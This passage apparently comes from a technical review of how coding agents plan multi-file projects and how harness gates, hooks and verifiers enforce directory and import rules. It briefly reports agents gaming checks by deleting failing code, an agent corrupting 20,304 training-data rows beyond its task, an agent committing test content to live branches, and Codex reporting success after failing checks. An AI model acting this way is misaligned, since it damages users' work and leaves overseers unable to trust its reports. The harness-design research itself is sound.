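In ProjectGen, a second model checks the output of each stage and sends back any problems it finds. At the skeleton stage, it also checks that the directories match the plan. These checks don't guarantee the layout, because ProjectGen moves on after a set number of rounds even if the second model still finds problems. Some functions were also left unfilled, so the finished programs crashed with "not implemented" errors.

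*RPG* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents the plan as a graph, called a Repository Planning Graph. The graph's top level corresponds to directories, the middle level to files and the lowest to functions and classes. Links between them record how data flows and what must come first. The paper's system, ZeroRepo, builds the graph, then works through it in order. For each function or class, it writes tests, then the code, and revises the code until the tests pass or it reaches a limit.

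*EVOCODEAGENT* (Zhao, Zhang and Liu, 2026) extends ProjectGen by updating the plan as the code develops. It also gives the judges deterministic tools, including one that detects missing files.

All three systems scored well above earlier methods that used the same model.

| System | Benchmark and model | Tests passed | Best earlier method with the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProjectGen | CodeProjectEval, GPT-4o | 9.3% | 0.8% (MetaGPT) |
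| ZeroRepo | RepoCraft, o3-mini | 69.7% | 6.0% (Paper2Code) |
| EvoCodeAgent | CodeProjectEval, GPT-5 | 27.7% | 18.1% (ProjectGen) |

CodeProjectEval contains 18 real Python projects, and RepoCraft requires replacements for six large ones, such as Django. MetaGPT and Paper2Code also divide the work among several model calls, so the comparisons don't test planning against no planning.

ProjectGen passed 310 of 3,348 tests with GPT-4o, but its gain is fragile because 285 of those passes came from one project. Without the judges and repair rounds, it passed 25, slightly fewer than MetaGPT's 28. Most of the improvement therefore came from checking and repairing the work, and the plan alone did little.

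ZeroRepo's advantage is much larger and holds across projects. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 passed 33.9% of the RepoCraft tests, about half ZeroRepo's rate, despite using a different and probably stronger model. The plan also seems to counter the tendency to write only a few files. With o3-mini, ZeroRepo produced an average of 272 files per project, compared with 10 for the OpenHands agent and 345 in the human-written originals. ZeroRepo also had a catalogue of 1.5 million software features, but on one project it still covered 87% of the expected types of feature without the catalogue, compared with 60% for Claude Code.

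ZeroRepo chose its own directories, so these results don't measure how well a system follows a layout that a user requested. The CodeProjectEval experiments come closer to measuring this, because every system's instructions included the original project's directory tree. The original projects average 12.7 files.

| System | Average files, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Average files, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 10.5 | 9.0 |
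| ProjectGen | 5.5 | 12.7 |
| EvoCodeAgent | 9.3 | 13.3 |

With DeepSeek-V3.2, ProjectGen produced fewer than half as many files as the originals contain, and fewer than MetaGPT, which has no separate architecture stage. Evidently, a model can leave out much of the requested tree even after planning it. With GPT-5, it came much closer to the original number of files, though a matching count doesn't show that the files had the right names or locations.

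The EvoCodeAgent study also measures "architecture consistency", or how closely the planned files, classes and functions match those in the original project. With GPT-5, EvoCodeAgent scored 86.0 out of 100 and ProjectGen 55.8. This is good evidence that deterministic tools and better checks help a model copy a supplied design into its plan. But the study measures this at the end of the architecture stage, before the system writes any code, so the score doesn't show whether the finished project followed the plan.

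### When the plan turns out to be wrong

Anyone who settles the file tree before writing code has to predict what the code will need. Holt, Luyten and van der Schaar (2023) argued in *L2MAC* that because plans are imperfect, a model will probably have to rewrite files it has already finished, so a system must let it change any of them. In one of ProjectGen's own projects, for example, the class diagrams omitted a function called `valid_year`. ProjectGen followed the diagrams exactly, and only a failing test revealed that the program needed the function.

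EvoCodeAgent addresses this by revising the plan and the code together. Before writing the code, it predicts which files will depend on which. After writing each file, it extracts the actual dependencies from the code and updates the plan. When it returns to a file, it uses the updated plan to choose which other files to show the model.

Switching off these updates lowered the share of tests passed from 27.7% to 21.1%. This drop supports revising the plan, but Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to showing the model the right files. On average, the model saw only about a third of the project at a time. Removing the tools lowered the pass rate more, to 10.9%, and removing the system's record of past repairs lowered it to 17.2%.

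These differences may also be partly due to chance. The version without updates scored 3.8 points lower on architecture consistency, even though the updates begin only after that measurement. If two runs can differ that much before the feature is active, the 6.6-point gap in pass rate is suggestive at best.

A similar method can keep a plan current after the project is finished. *Closing the Loop* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) updates a planning graph from each commit instead of rebuilding it, which reduces maintenance overhead by 95.7%. When a function changes, the method updates its description in the graph, but moves the function to another part of the graph only if its purpose no longer fits where it was.

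Revising a plan to match the code is risky when the user has specified part of the structure. Suppose a route in the bookmark service imports from `repositories/`, which the user has forbidden. A system that records actual dependencies would add that import to its plan, so the plan would match the code even though both break the user's rule. EvoCodeAgent's judges can still consult the original requirements, but Zhao and colleagues don't test whether that prevents this problem.

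It is safer to keep the user's requirements separate from the model's plan. Only the user could change the five directories and the import rule, while the model could add files, split a service in two or move functions between files in the same layer. This answers most of the objection to early planning, because the parts most likely to need revision are usually ones the user never specified.

### Why agents are harder to constrain

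A schema suits a model that returns the whole project in one reply, because the software can prevent the reply from ending until every key is present. An agent, however, writes files through a series of tool calls, and no single call contains the whole project.

OpenAI's *function calling* guide explains that a JSON schema defines the arguments of a function tool. A harness could therefore offer a file-writing tool that accepts only approved paths, and constrained decoding would stop the agent from using it to create `repository/bookmark_repository.py`. But a schema for one call can't require the agent to make six others, so every call can be valid even if the agent never writes `models/bookmark.py`.

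Agents can also bypass such a tool. Most have a shell, and Mini-SWE-Agent has no other tool, so a single command can create, move or delete any file. OpenAI's custom tools accept free text instead of JSON, and in an example from Microsoft, GPT-5 passes a raw database query to one. Sending code this way avoids the escaping problem but removes the schema's control over the path.

A tool may have a schema that isn't enforced during generation. *better models worse tools*, a 2026 blog post about the edit tool in the coding agent Pi, distinguishes asking a model for valid JSON from blocking invalid tokens. Without blocking, the model is only following a convention it learned in training, and it can add fields that the tool doesn't have.

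Planning systems avoid some of these problems by taking decisions away from the model. ProjectGen requests one planned file at a time, so the program around the model can track which files are still needed. ZeroRepo can also stop once it has processed the whole graph. Luo, Yin and colleagues tested this by rebuilding existing projects from either a graph or ordinary documentation. With the graph, the system stopped only after processing every item, and it covered 98.5% of the original feature types. With documentation, the agent decided when to stop, and it wrote only about 17% as much code as the original projects contained. The graph also contained more information about the project's organisation, so the stopping rule doesn't explain the whole difference.

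There is little direct evidence on whether a planning system beats an ordinary agent given the same design. Zhao, Zhang and Liu compared EvoCodeAgent with Claude Code on one project, with both running DeepSeek-V3.2. EvoCodeAgent passed 51.4% of the tests and Claude Code 18.8%, while using more than three times as many tokens. This is weak evidence about current agents, because it covers only one project and uses a model that Claude Code wasn't designed for. The best current agents complete most of the small projects in Zero2Repo without a separate planning system, so adding one has less room to improve the results, at least in whether the program works.

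## Does blocking unfinished work enforce the structure?

Blocking unfinished work keeps a structural fault out of the accepted code if the verifier detects it. Blocking can't make the agent repair the fault, so some runs end with no accepted project. Current models mostly follow a clearly written import rule without being blocked, so blocking is mainly useful for occasional lapses, weaker models and unwritten rules. Nobody appears to have measured how much blocking helps agents deliver a requested set of directories.

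### Requests, feedback loops and gates

A *gate* is a check whose failure blocks the next action, such as ending a turn, committing or merging. An instruction such as "No file in `routes/` may import from `repositories/`" is only a request, so the agent can finish without following it. A feedback loop runs the verifier and returns its findings, but the harness may still hand over a faulty project once the loop reaches its limit. A gate prevents this by blocking the handover until the check passes.

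In *Hooks That Stop the Agent From Claiming "Done"*, Martinelli (2026) calls a rule in CLAUDE.md "a wish" and a failing build "a fact". An instruction to run the checks before finishing has the same weakness as any other instruction. The agent has to remember it, run the right command, read the result correctly and report it accurately, and the final message can look fine even if one of those steps failed (Sarajčić, 2026, *The agent said it ran the checks*).

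A gate and a feedback loop can exist separately. In Gillen's example, a failed check on a proposed change blocks the merge, but it becomes a repair loop only if something passes the failure back to an agent for another attempt. The distinction between checking and blocking comes from Wijesiriwardena's *Manufacturing Backpressure in Coding Agent Harnesses* (2026), which describes blocking as a way to slow an agent down until its work has been proven.

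A gate also needs a third result besides pass and fail, because the checker itself can break. If Import Linter can't parse `routes/bookmarks.py`, the agent should fix that file. If Import Linter can't parse its own configuration, the agent isn't at fault, and an error message might lead it to change correct code. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) distinguishes these cases by who owns the faulty file. Before the run, the developer declares which files the agent may not change. A fault in one of those files means the checker is broken, and a fault anywhere else counts as a failure in the agent's work.

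### Where to put the gate

The same verifier can run when the agent tries to end its turn, before a commit, or before a merge. Gillen's example service runs it at all three points.

**A check at the end of a turn** sends the error to the agent that wrote the code while the project is still in its context. In Claude Code, developers set this up with a Stop hook, a script that the harness runs once per turn and that can return a decision, according to Anthropic's hooks reference. For the bookmark service, the hook would report that `models/` was missing when the agent said it had finished, and the agent would have to continue. Checking paths and imports takes little time, but the hook also runs after turns in which the agent only answered a question. The tokens used by each extra attempt are the larger expense.

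This gate works only in a harness that supports it. In IBM's coding agent Bob, a hook can block a file from being written but can't stop the agent from finishing, as Eisele explains in *IBM Bob Lifecycle Hooks for Agentic Development* (2026). A badly written hook can also let faults through. An older version of Anthropic's documentation describes a flag, `stop_hook_active`, that developers can check to prevent the agent from running indefinitely. If the hook lets the agent stop whenever that flag is set, the agent gets one round of feedback and can then finish with the fault still there.

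**Before a commit,** the error goes to whoever runs `git commit`, either the agent or a developer. The check runs on every commit, including those that save partial work, so a gate that requires all five directories stops a developer from committing `routes/` and `services/` before writing any tests. The import rule is better suited to a pre-commit check because it should hold at every stage of the project.

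Commit gates are easy to bypass. Git's `--no-verify` option skips them, and a fresh copy of a repository doesn't include them until someone installs them. They can also misreport a result. Rulestack's *The test gate that passed a failing build* describes a commit gate that reported success on a failing build because of how its script handled pipes and exit codes. A later check on the server caught the fault. In most shells, a command such as `lint-imports | tail` succeeds whenever `tail` does, even if the import check failed.

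**Before a merge,** a continuous integration (CI) server, which automatically checks changes before they join the main code, downloads a fresh copy of the proposed change and runs the verifier on it. Any error appears beside the proposed change, usually for a developer to read. By then the agent's session may have ended, so a new session may have to reread the code before repairing it. Feedback is slowest at this stage, but the gate applies to everyone's code, whichever tool they used. For Bob projects, Eisele recommends leaving the final decision to CI.

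The table shows how a simple verifier would perform in each position. The verifier checks that the five directories exist on disk and that no route imports from the database layer.

| What happens in the bookmark service | End of turn | Before commit | Before merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent adds a forbidden import | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| The agent creates `models/` but leaves it empty | Gets through | Gets through | Blocked |
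| The session hits its time limit with `tests/` missing | Gate may never run | Blocked | Blocked |
| A teammate adds a forbidden import and skips the commit hook | Gate never runs | Gets through | Blocked |
| `services/` contains only stubs | Gets through | Gets through | Gets through |

Only the merge gate catches the empty directory, because it checks a fresh copy from Git. The last column holds only if the repository requires the check to pass and no administrator overrides it. It doesn't cover code that people run before merging it.

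### Gillen's experiment with one import rule

Gillen's experiment tested a written rule with and without automated checks, in a few hundred agent sessions with five models from two vendors. The agents worked on a small Python order-handling service whose controllers (the equivalent of `routes/`) must not import from the repository layer. Import Linter checks for such imports, and its message can be sent back so the agent can fix them.

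Gillen found that current models were surprisingly good at following a rule stated in the instruction file, having expected to show that agents forget written rules under pressure and need failing checks to make them comply. But the same file that worked on a current model failed almost every time on the previous generation, and the two vendors' models responded quite differently.

This fits the low compliance with architecture rules that Voria and colleagues found in older commits. It also means that a team can lose adherence by switching to a cheaper or older model, even if its instructions stay the same.

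The experiment tested one rule in one small service, with a few hundred sessions spread across five models. If 300 sessions were split evenly among the models, with and without checks, each combination would have only 30. A model that followed the rule in all 30 could still break it up to about 10% of the time. The difference between model generations is too large to be explained by chance, but the sample is too small to tell whether a current model breaks the rule in 1% or 5% of sessions. The experiment also didn't test whether agents create requested directories.

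Gillen recommends starting with the written rule and adding a check for the boundaries that matter most. Rules that rarely apply can then move out of the instruction file and into checks, which use no tokens until they run. If a check keeps failing, its rule should go back into the instructions. Checks also help find unwritten rules, which Gillen says are usually the ones agents break.

### Glite ARF and mandatory directories

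The closest real example of a check that blocks work when requested directories are missing is Glite ARF, a framework for running many coding agents on one research project (Philippov, Katunin and colleagues, *Glite ARF*, 2026). Agents work on separate tasks, each with its own folder, Git branch and proposed change. Every task folder must follow a fixed layout. If a mandatory subdirectory is missing, a verifier reports the error `FD-E001`, which blocks both commit and merge. The verifier also rejects unlisted files at the top level of the folder. Less serious findings only produce warnings.

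Another gate rejects changes outside the task's own folder, except to a short list of shared configuration files. This rule followed an incident in which an agent was supposed to add 2,244 rows of test data but also recalculated the training data, corrupting 20,304 existing rows.

Before relying on gates, the researchers tried writing better prompts. They report that across thousands of agent runs, the failure rate for rules stated only in prompts stayed "in the low single digits". That rate is low for any one task, but the failures add up over a project. If 3% of 305 merges broke a given rule, that would be about nine merges.

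The framework's records cover 305 merges in two research projects, and no task corrupted another task's data or the main branch. The framework's own scripts made up about a quarter of all commands but only about 1% of the running time. Path checks of this kind evidently take little time to run, although the 1% doesn't appear to include the time agents spent repairing rejected work.

These results don't show how much the gates helped. Nobody ran the same projects without the verifiers, so it's unknown how many of the 305 recorded merges would otherwise have been faulty. Each agent also worked in its own copy of the repository, which would have prevented some of the damage on its own. The verifiers' detection rates haven't been measured either, but Philippov and colleagues plan to measure them by planting known faults in test projects.

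### What blocking does without a verifier

The best controlled evidence on end-of-turn gates comes from gates that contain no verifier. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on subsets of Terminal-Bench, which has command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, which has bugs from real projects. When the agent tried to finish, some gates sent a prompt to inspect its changes, and others sent a rejection with an instruction to continue. For comparison, a separate, cheaper model reviewed the work and returned its findings.

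| Method | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench | Cost compared with no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent to inspect its changes | +0.7 points | +0.5 points | |
| Reject the work (three versions) | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.5 to 1.8 times |
| Review by a separate model (four versions) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.0 to 1.25 times |

Rejecting unfinished work helped somewhat, but it caused a lot of extra work for a small gain. In the versions that sent the rejection as a user message, agents then changed files in 86% to 96% of the runs where the gate fired. Most of those changes can't have turned a failure into a success, since the average gain was at most about six points.

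The separate reviewer often did better because it could give the agent something specific to fix. In one task, the agent had to write a search pattern that extracted dates from a log. The reviewer tried the pattern on a line with the date before the network address and reported that it missed the date. The agent then corrected the pattern. A structural verifier gives similarly specific findings, so a gate that reports "`models/` is missing" should work better than these bare rejections, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test one.

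Reopening finished work can also damage it. After one request to recheck, Kimi-K2.7-Code tested a deployment by committing test content to the live branches without removing it afterward. The task failed, but the ordinary run without a gate passed.

### Blocking actions in the wrong order

Some project rules concern the order of an agent's actions, such as running the structural check before committing. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) expresses such rules in a formal language and tests each action before the agent carries it out. It compares two ways of blocking. With "block-and-warn", the harness blocks the action and explains why, but lets it through if the agent repeats it unchanged. With "soft-block", the harness ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

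Each model had 360 runs per setting. The scores show the weighted share of rules followed.

| Model | No blocking | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 61.7% | 71.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.9% | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87.4% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6% | 86.7% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.9% | 89.6% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.5% | 82.3% | 73.9% |
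| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1% | 89.1% | 72.4% |
| Average | 76.4% | 85.5% | 74.7% |

The milder method, block-and-warn, worked better, raising compliance for five of the seven models. Ending the run gave the lowest score for three models (the paper's text says four, but its table shows three). A run that ends early can't complete the remaining steps, so it breaks every rule that requires them. Even block-and-warn raised the share of correct final answers by only 1.9 percentage points on average.

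The tasks used artificial arithmetic tools with names like `tool_a`, so the percentages don't carry over to code projects, but the method shows which structural constraints a harness can enforce during a session. The harness can block a forbidden import as soon as the agent tries to write it. But a rule that something must eventually happen can't fail until the run is over, because the agent might still do it. A rule requiring a `models/` directory works this way, so only a gate at the end of the work can catch a missing one.

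### Gates that pass bad work

A gate enforces only what its verifier tests. If the verifier checks only paths and imports, a stub will pass wherever the gate runs. An agent can also pass a check by deleting the code that fails it, as some agents did in Wynter's experiment, and checks are even weaker if the agent can edit them.

Some checks pass because the thing they should inspect is missing, as an import check can when a layer doesn't exist. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this vacuity, and found 47 such checks in their own published collection of agent workflows, all of which had passed review. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations that resembled known ones, so it never examined an invented case from an unfamiliar source.

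A second fault arises when the agent writes the file manifest that the gate checks the project against. If the agent leaves `models/` out of both the manifest and the project, the project will pass even an exact check. The manifest should therefore come from the user's request.

After repairing their gates, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested them on 209 deliberately broken pieces of work, and the gates accepted none. But the same set of faults had guided the repairs. When they tested the same repaired gates on a new family of faults, the gates accepted 23.3%.

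Developers can add a model judge for questions such as whether business rules sit in the right layer. If work must pass both the judge and the deterministic checks, adding the judge can't let through anything those checks reject. It can only block more work, including some that is good.

### Gates that block good work or never open

A false reject does more harm in a gate than in a report, because nobody can proceed until someone corrects the rule. If a developer forgets the Import Linter setting that permits indirect imports, the gate will block the design the user requested. An agent might then break a correct project to pass the gate. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (2026) describes a gate that required fresh proof of testing before each push to the shared repository. Every push regenerated the proof, which counted as an unsaved change and made the next check fail, so no push could succeed.

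Even a correct gate needs a limit on time or attempts. In one run in Zhang and colleagues' study, the reviewer found a real fault, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before finishing the repair. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a system that gives agents up to 30 attempts at a mathematical proof and then records a failure. A gate for a software project must record failure just as clearly. Sarajčić found that Codex could report a completed turn, with a success exit code, after using up its allowance for failed checks, so a program that read only the exit code would accept the faulty project.

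More attempts also give faulty projects more chances to be accepted. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of faulty projects and rejects 1% of correct ones, and the agent gets three independent attempts. The table compares a model that follows the rule 95% of the time with one that follows it 10% of the time. The figures are illustrative, and useful error messages would improve the results.

| Result after up to three attempts | Model at 95% | Model at 10% |
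|---|---|---|
| Accepted, rule followed | 99.7% | 26% |
| Accepted, rule broken | 0.3% | 12% |
| Still blocked | Under 0.1% | 63% |

The gate removes nearly all the remaining faults for the stronger model. For the weaker one, it mostly turns faulty projects into unfinished ones, and almost a third of the projects that pass still break the rule.
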